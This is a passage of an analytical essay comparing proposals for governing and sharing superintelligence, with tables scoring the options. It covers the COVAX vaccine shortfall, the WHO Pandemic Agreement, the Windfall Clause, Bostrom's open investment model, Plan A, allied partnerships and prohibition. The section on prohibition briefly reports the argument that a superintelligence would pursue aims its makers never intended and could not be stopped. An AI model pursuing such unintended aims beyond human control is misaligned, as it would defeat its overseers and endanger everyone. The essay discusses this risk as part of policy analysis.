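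One reason for the vaccine shortage was that rich governments publicly supported COVAX while buying directly from manufacturers. Everyone interviewed for *Public Health and Political Corporate Social Responsibility* named these deals as an obstacle. By the time COVAX had enough money to buy vaccines, other customers had reserved much of the supply. One interviewee described countries that had secured enough to vaccinate their people three times over. COVAX also declined to take a position on whether governments should suspend vaccine patents, and *Shared health governance, mutual collective accountability, and transparency in COVAX* discusses this as another possible reason for the shortage.

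The other main reason was India's export ban. Nearly three-quarters of COVAX's initial supply came from one company in India, as *Outlook of pandemic preparedness in a post-COVID-19 world* recounts. When a huge wave of infections hit India in March 2021, its government stopped exports, and COVAX fell 90 million doses short. Health Policy Watch reported that COVAX cut its target for the year to 930 million doses.

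India's decision is easy to understand, since its own people were dying. An American president might make a similar decision about computing power during a war or a cyberattack, and other countries would then have no second supplier of frontier AI.

COVAX delivered nearly two billion doses, but it took until the end of 2023. Gavi (2023), one of the organisations that ran the scheme, estimates that it prevented at least 2.7 million deaths in poorer countries. Two-dose coverage in those countries reached 57 per cent, compared with 67 per cent worldwide. Gavi also says that having no cash at the start limited COVAX's ability to sign early contracts. To avoid this, a project could put money into a separate fund before it built anything valuable.

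### The Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted its Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, partly to prevent the same thing from happening again. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous viruses and bacteria, and manufacturers would share the vaccines, tests and treatments they developed from them.

Under the text reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2025), each participating manufacturer would aim to make 20 per cent of its production available to the WHO as it came off the line in a pandemic emergency, donating at least half of that and offering the rest at affordable prices. A company making 100 million doses a month would give away at least 10 million and reserve up to another 10 million. Poor countries would no longer have to wait until rich ones had finished buying. An AI project could similarly reserve a fifth of its computing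 time each day, which would be easier to check than a promise of future profits.

None of this is in force. Countries can't sign the agreement until they have adopted an annex with the detailed rules, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. In May 2026 they gave themselves more time to finish the annex, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the goal. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) quotes the Brazilian ambassador on considerable progress in November.

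The main dispute is over whether companies must sign binding standard contracts before they get access to samples or data, as developing countries want. Pakistan objected to replacing these contracts with "voluntary contributions or goodwill assistance" (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). In November Algeria, speaking for African countries, rejected a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). A country can't take back a virus's genetic sequence after sharing it, so it wants to agree beforehand on what it will get in return.

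The European Union worries that rigid contracts would slow research and lead companies to avoid the system. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, explains that both sides' models include binding contracts. The two sides disagree about when the obligations should begin and whether the annex should contain complete contracts or only minimum terms.

Even a finished annex might not stop another export ban. The agreement only recognises the importance of keeping emergency trade measures targeted and temporary, and its compliance system must be "non-punitive". A member may leave after two years by giving a year's notice. The United States, home to Pfizer and Moderna, left the WHO in January 2026.

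### Pledges by companies

Companies can make promises without waiting for a treaty. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a legally binding pledge that companies would sign while extreme profits were still unlikely. In the earlier example, the pledge would cost a company $900 billion. If the company thought it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of making that much profit, the expected cost of signing would be $900 million. The pledge would be cheap to sign, but once the profits arrived, the company would owe a thousand times that expected cost and be far more tempted to escape it.

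No leading AI company is known to have signed one. OpenAI came closest with its cap on returns, which limited its first investors to 100 times what they put in. It replaced the cap in October 2025, when its non-profit received about 26 per cent of the company and a right to more shares if the company's value grew enough.

Leaving that extra right aside, the change helps the non-profit in ordinary circumstances and hurts it in the extreme ones the cap was meant for. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion under the original cap. If the company returned $500 billion, the non-profit would have received nothing under the cap but would get $130 billion under the new arrangement. If the company returned $10 trillion, the non-profit would have received $9 trillion under the cap but would now get $2.6 trillion.

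OpenAI had also planned to end the non-profit's control of the company, but dropped the plan in 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. An international project would have no attorney general to oversee it.

Some promises come from individuals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. The sum could be enormous, but the donors would choose who received it, and the pledge doesn't cover the company's profits.

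### Promises to countries outside the project

Countries that stayed out would have the least protection. The promise in MacAskill's draft to respect their sovereignty covers only those in good standing. A country could lose that standing by, for instance, training a forbidden model or launching a cyberattack on a member. The project's members would decide whether it had done so, and they would also control the superintelligence from which it needed protection.

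The draft could easily let members stop a country's payments for breaking the rules but keep the promise to respect its sovereignty, with an exception for whatever force was necessary to stop a dangerous training run. It would also need to define a violation of sovereignty. Invading a country clearly is one, but an AI that persuaded millions of voters to change their government is a less clear case.

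Better wording wouldn't make the project's promise credible. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The United States and Britain had not promised to defend Ukraine with their own forces.

Outsiders could ask for some of the same safeguards as members. Bostrom's system of signed messages could include keys for countries such as India and Brazil, so that a large enough group of outsiders could stop the data centres. But members would worry about blackmail, and a rival such as China might use its key to gain time for a secret project. The project could instead give outsiders defensive technology early, such as AI that finds and repairs weaknesses in their power grids and military networks. Outsiders would keep the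 repairs even if the project later broke its word, although a much more capable AI might find new weaknesses.

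## How the alternatives compare

Even a badly flawed project could be better than what would happen without it. Forethought names three main alternatives to a project run by several democracies: a US government project, private companies under regulation, and a global project led by the United Nations. People's views of the project will depend on which of these they think is likely. If the US government is about to take over the country's AI companies, a nine-country project would give the other eight countries more say. If several companies would keep competing without the project, it would leave customers with one supplier and put companies under a new authority.

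A purely American project would give no vote to 96 per cent of the world's people, and even Americans might have little control over it. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman, the vice-president, learned of it only after President Roosevelt's death. A UN project would represent far more people, but Bostrom doubts that those who now hold power and money would agree to it. It would also have to keep secrets while employing staff from nearly 200 countries. Most other proposals try to share AI more widely than an American project would, without needing the whole world's agreement.

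### Shares that anyone can buy

Under Bostrom's open global investment model, ordinary companies build AGI, and people, pension funds and governments everywhere can buy shares in them. Several companies might compete, or the host government might favour a single "AGI Corp" by letting it buy its competitors and keeping chips from them. Bostrom doesn't favour either version. Rival powers could invest too, with any one country perhaps allowed up to 20 per cent of the shares.

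The model is attractive mainly because it resembles what already exists, so it could start without a treaty or public money. Bostrom also hopes that Chinese officials and business people who owned part of an American company would be less eager to race against or sabotage it. He doesn't expect this to make China give up its own AI development.

Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to show that the model is fairer than nationalisation. The coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when everybody has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. If a fraction *p* of people share everything equally and the rest get nothing, the Gini is 1 − *p*. The United States has 4.2 per cent of the world's people, so an American project would have a Gini of about 0.96 even if all Americans benefited equally. Bostrom puts the Gini for ownership of the world's shares at 0.90 to 0.92.

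But this compares his model with a national project. The nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan have about 9 per cent of the world's people, so dividing the equity equally among them alone would give 0.91, the same as the stock market. MacAskill would instead give the United States 52 of the founders' 67 points of equity, which raises the figure to 0.94. Adding the 10 points reserved for countries in good standing and the 23 points for sale lowers it to about 0.87.

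| Who receives the gains | Gini |
| --- | --- |
| All Americans, equally | 0.96 |
| Everyone in the nine founding countries, equally | 0.91 |
| The same people, with the founders' equity split 52 to 15 | 0.94 |
| Everyone, under MacAskill's full plan | about 0.87 |
| The world's shareholders, by Bostrom's estimate | 0.90–0.92 |

MacAskill's plan looks slightly more equal than open investment, but only if every country is in good standing and every government passes its share on equally to its citizens. The 0.87 also assumes that people buy the 23 points in the same pattern as other shares. It measures only how money is distributed. The figure for influence over ordinary decisions is still 0.96, because the United States could make those decisions alone.

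Bostrom's own estimate is also rough. He starts from a measured Gini of 0.89 for all wealth and raises it because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, the richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent of public shares but about 35 per cent of wealth. The world figure depends heavily on how many people own no shares. If nine people in ten own none, and the richest 1 per cent own 70 per cent of shares while the other 9 per cent own the rest equally, the Gini is 0.96, as bad as the American project. If only eight in ten own none, it is 0.93. There may therefore be no gap between open investment and nationalisation.

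### Votes for the rich and power for the host

A more basic objection is that people who can afford more shares get more votes. Norway, with fewer than six million people, owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares through its oil fund. If AGI Corp were worth $5 trillion, 1 per cent of it would cost $50 billion, more than Nigeria's federal government planned to spend in 2025. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but replies that they would probably have even less under an American project or a privately held company. Charities or governments could also buy shares on their behalf.

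Even people who own shares may not control much. Three American fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, cast about a quarter of the votes in the largest American companies. Bostrom compares this to voters choosing representatives, but a teacher whose pension fund uses BlackRock usually can't vote BlackRock out. His model also allows several classes of shares, and in his illustration the most powerful class carries 1,000 votes a share. If 1 per cent of the shares were of that class and the rest had one vote each, the owners of that 1 per cent would have 91 per cent of the votes. He would like both profits and votes to be widely held, but a company's founders usually want to keep control.

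The host country would have a great deal of power over AGI Corp without owning any shares. The US government could forbid the company to release a product or sell it abroad, and foreign shareholders could only complain or sue. Bostrom thinks a fast intelligence explosion would require unusually close ties between the company and the government, because ordinary regulation would be too slow. Foreign investors could then own part of a company that followed the US government's instructions on its most important decisions.

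The host would also take much of the profit in tax. American corporate tax is 21 per cent, and the standard tax on dividends paid to foreigners is 30 per cent, so $100 of profit would be worth about $55 to an investor in a country without a tax treaty. Bostrom concedes that under an Intelsat-style project, other countries might get better tax terms and feel that the arrangement was more legitimate.

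Open investment has an advantage on the right to rule, because an ordinary company claims no right to ban its competitors. That advantage disappears in the version with a single AGI Corp, where the government suppresses rivals for the benefit of shareholders. On concentration of power, Bostrom argues that the company and the government would each have some power to resist the other. This is plausible when they disagree, but if the president and the chief executive want the same thing, the other shareholders are in much the same position as New Zealand in MacAskill's plan.

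### Many developers under a US-China agreement

Plan A keeps competition but tries to slow it down. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes it through a story in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the agreement. In the post announcing it, also titled *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it a recommendation, not a prediction.

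The two governments first take control of new chips and find the existing ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the text, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The chips go to data centres that both countries can inspect. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba keep training and selling models there, under a limit on ability that rises at the same rate in both countries. In the mid-2030s, everyone stops raising the limit at about the level of the best human experts and uses those systems to work on alignment.

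The companies would also publish their research. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the plan, says they should reveal "everything but the model weights". Outsiders could then check how a company trained its AI and which values it was trying to build in. Dozens of companies around the world could also catch up with the leaders. This openness is nearly the opposite of MAGIC's secrecy, and it would give the public much more of the information that Buchanan and Keohane think it needs. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as the main way governments would decide what to regulate.

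The plan depends almost as much on controlling chips as a single project does, because publishing training methods would be reckless if anyone could buy the chips to use them. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret programme using the missing 1.5 per cent of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

If the agreement collapsed after several years, the countries would start racing with far more computing power than before. Kokotajlo thinks they might have 10 or even 100 times as much. If progress were proportional to computing power, a year's work would then take between about four days and five weeks. To prevent this, each side would be able to destroy the other's new data centres, but would have to leave its own open to attack too.

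*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch. Nobody has an equally clear signal that a training run has become dangerous. A government might therefore destroy data centres by mistake, or because its own economy depended on them less. The critique also argues that China probably would not feel threatened enough to sign, since it leads in batteries, robots and electricity and is only months behind in AI. Plan A's proponents reply that whoever is behind has more reason to want a deal.

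### Who decides under Plan A

Plan A has no voting rule. At one point in the story, a Chinese company gets promising results with an AI that keeps learning while it works. American regulators want to ban such systems, but Chinese regulators don't. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. The critique argues that treaties are supposed to replace this kind of bargaining, as the WTO's dispute settlement procedure does, and that governments would hesitate to expose their economies without such a procedure.

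Plan A's defenders answer that even an agreement without such a procedure would be better than the present situation, and that they would welcome a better design. They may be right, but the plan gives very little say to countries other than the United States and China, which together have about a fifth of the world's people. Astral Codex Ten describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who follow the rules in return for access to AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. The other eight founders in MacAskill's proposal would at least have a written share of the votes, though often not enough to change a decision.

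Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies, so no world authority would claim a right to rule. But in practice, two governments would set the limit for everybody, because they would control the chips that any country wanting to go faster would need. That country would not have consented to the limit any more than a country under MAGIC's embargo would have consented to the embargo.

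Competition might spread the gains widely, because companies would have a reason to cut prices. The plan would give each American a yearly dividend that grows from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. For about 345 million people, the 2035 dividend would total more than $550 trillion, over four times the world's present annual output. The forecast assumes growth that no country has ever come close to, and the plan has no comparable formula for the share that goes to foreigners.

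Power would be less concentrated than under a single project in one important respect, because dozens of companies in several countries would have frontier AI. But almost all of it would run in data centres that governments could watch. According to the critique, the plan guarantees that nobody will store consumers' conversations, but this guarantee covers only 100,000 chips' worth of computing power, and the plan allows a million times as much without any such protection. People who used AI to run their businesses or plan election campaigns would have to trust both governments not to look. The defenders say the plan could work with much more private computing, and surveillance would be worse in a race.

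A commenter on the critique objects more broadly that whenever a group of governments can carry out a plan that spreads power, it can also carry out a very similar plan that leaves the power with itself, and it would usually prefer the second. This applies at least as strongly to a single project, since its members would be the only people with the technology. Public research would make a switch to the second plan easier to notice, but wouldn't by itself stop it.

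Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview with Kokotajlo, report that its authors give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if it does happen, but he still thinks every alternative is worse. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by thezvi, summarises the alternatives as sabotaging rival countries' AI, using the leader's head start to work on safety, continuing to race, or shutting everything down.

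### Partnerships of some states

Countries that dislike depending on the United States or China could build their own AI together. A blueprint published at Oxford in November 2025 proposes such a partnership, on the reasoning that countries such as France, Canada, Japan and India are too small to compete alone but could pool their money, engineers and computing. The partnership would need much less authority than a single global project, because it would not have to ban anyone else's work. It could also represent far more people, since almost four-fifths of humanity lives outside the United States and China.

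A coalition without the United States or China would start a long way behind. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. Everyone else had roughly a tenth, and private companies owned much of that. Members might spend heavily on a model little better than a Chinese one they could download for free. They would at least control their own model, and nobody could cut off their access to it.

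*A CERN for AI is a distraction, push for an IAEA instead* argues that a new laboratory trying to catch up would do little for safety. A project that paused and merged all the existing companies would do much more, but is probably unrealistic. The essay argues instead for a treaty banning the most dangerous uses and developments, then a body to verify compliance. It also warns against seeking independence without gaining leverage over the leaders. The middle powers might get more from the leaders by bargaining over the chipmaking machines and memory chips they already supply than by building a third-best AI.

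The allied partnership is closer to MacAskill's plan. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs in one large public-private project. Three other institutions would operate alongside it. National regulators would assess large training runs before they began and models before release. An International AI Agency would check the regulators. A Secure Chips Agreement would bar countries without a certified regulator from importing advanced chips.

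Separating the developer from the inspector improves on MAGIC, where the same institution would be both. An agency with some independence could tell the allied project to stop. But the project's owners would control most of the chips and could decide how seriously to take the agency's findings. The comparison with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is also less reassuring than it sounds. That treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while they negotiate towards disarmament, and countries without such weapons have complained for decades about how little the five have done. The allies would similarly have the best AI while asking others to accept limits, and countries such as Brazil and Indonesia would want to know what they would get in return.

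### Superintelligence for everyone

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, rejects the idea of a central project. In July 2025 he published a letter calling for "personal superintelligence", an AI that helps each person pursue their own goals. He contrasted it with a plan to automate all valuable work centrally, after which humanity would "live on a dole of its output". He argued that past progress came from people choosing their own aims. Two centuries ago most people were farmers, and machines freed their descendants to do other things.

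This approach answers the question of whose values AI should follow better than any committee could, at least for choices that affect only the user. A Catholic nun and an atheist would not have to agree on a specification, and nobody would need a right to rule anyone else. If AI protected everybody equally well, it would be hard for one person to dominate the rest.

But everyone would need computing power as well as software. By the Stanford figure given earlier, dividing the world's AI capacity equally would give each person one H100 chip for three minutes a day. Whoever could afford a thousand chips would have a much more powerful personal superintelligence. Most people would also depend on a company's servers. Zuckerberg has about 61 per cent of the votes at Meta, although he owns only about 13 per cent of its shares. His plan would distribute the use of superintelligence but leave much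 of the control with people like him.

The more serious danger is that some users would want to hurt others. If one person in a million would use superintelligence to start a pandemic, there would be about 8,000 such people. Zuckerberg acknowledges new safety risks and says that Meta will be careful about which models it lets people download. But a company that refuses dangerous requests is setting limits for all its users, and they can reasonably ask who gave it that job. Competition would let them switch to another company, but it would also let people who want to start a pandemic look for the least careful company.

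### Superintelligence for no one

ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* takes the opposite position, that governments should prohibit superintelligence because it could cause human extinction. Andrea Miotti, who helped write the MAGIC proposal, founded ControlAI. Yudkowsky and the researcher Nate Soares made the case at length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would pursue aims its makers had not intended, and that people could not stop it.

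If they are right, an international laboratory is no safer than any other, and everyone would die even if thirty governments sat on its board. Changing who owns the machines by treaty wouldn't give the engineers knowledge that nobody has. Soares also doubts Plan A for this reason. According to thezvi, he expects people working on alignment with AI's help to reach wrong answers and press on.

Supporters of a single project can reply that it would have more time without rivals. That makes the project safer only if it uses the time and is willing to conclude that it still doesn't know enough. MAGIC would at first be almost the same as a prohibition, because it would stop whenever it couldn't prove its next model safe. The main difference is that MAGIC would keep a trained staff and a large data centre ready. That would speed up safety research, but it would also make it easier for an impatient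 future director to proceed without that proof.

Prohibition would have to be as strict as the project's own ban and would need inspectors to enforce it, but nobody would have to own superintelligence, choose its values or divide its profits. Of all the proposals, it fits most easily within the limited powers that an emergency can justify. Public opinion may favour it too. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence for now, 64 per cent of American adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. The poll does not show worldwide consent, because it covered only one country and its question did not mention inspectors or the medicines that a ban could forgo.

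Not building superintelligence would mean giving up whatever it would have provided. Existing AI could still spread, but people might wait much longer for some cures. Supporters of this option think that is worth accepting to avoid extinction. People who put the risk of extinction at 0.1 per cent rather than 50 per cent probably won't agree.

The AI Futures Project sympathises with a shutdown but doesn't recommend it, mainly because it expects the agreement to break down. Astral Codex Ten cites the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years, and the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which expired in 2026. Other agreements have lasted much longer, including the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But giving up those chemicals became cheap once industry had replacements, and nothing would replace superintelligence. If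 a shutdown agreement had a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have only a 36 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. A single project's ban could also collapse, though its members would have some profits to lose.

### The options side by side

In the table, E marks entries based mainly on measurements or the record of existing institutions, and A marks entries based mainly on argument about institutions or AI systems that don't yet exist.

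| Option | Right to rule | Spread of gains | Concentration of power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single project with nine founders | Founders have 9% of the world's people, and outsiders must still obey the ban (E) | Fairly wide if members keep their promises after AGI (A) | Very high, with checks that may fail after AGI (A) |
| US national project | No vote for 96% of people (E) | Foreigners depend on American generosity (A) | Very high, with no foreign members to object (A) |
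| Open global investment | No ban to justify, unless the host allows only one company (A) | Very unequal, because share ownership is (E) | Company and host government may check each other (A) |
| Plan A | Two governments set the limits, but the public can see the research (A) | Wide through competition, with no formula for poor countries (A) | Many developers, under heavy government monitoring (A) |
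| Partnership outside the US and China | Needs no power over outsiders (A) | Members start with about a tenth of the world's AI computing power (E) | Lower, because it adds a competitor (A) |
| US-led allied partnership | Allies consent, but other countries face limits on chips (A) | Mostly to the allies (A) | High, with a separate inspector (A) |
| Personal superintelligence | Users choose for themselves, and companies set the limits (A) | Wide use, but a few companies own most of the chips (E) | Low only if people have similar computing power (A) |
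| Prohibition | Needs the fewest powers, but must bind every country (A) | Nothing from superintelligence, while existing AI keeps getting cheaper (A) | Little change unless somebody cheats (A) |
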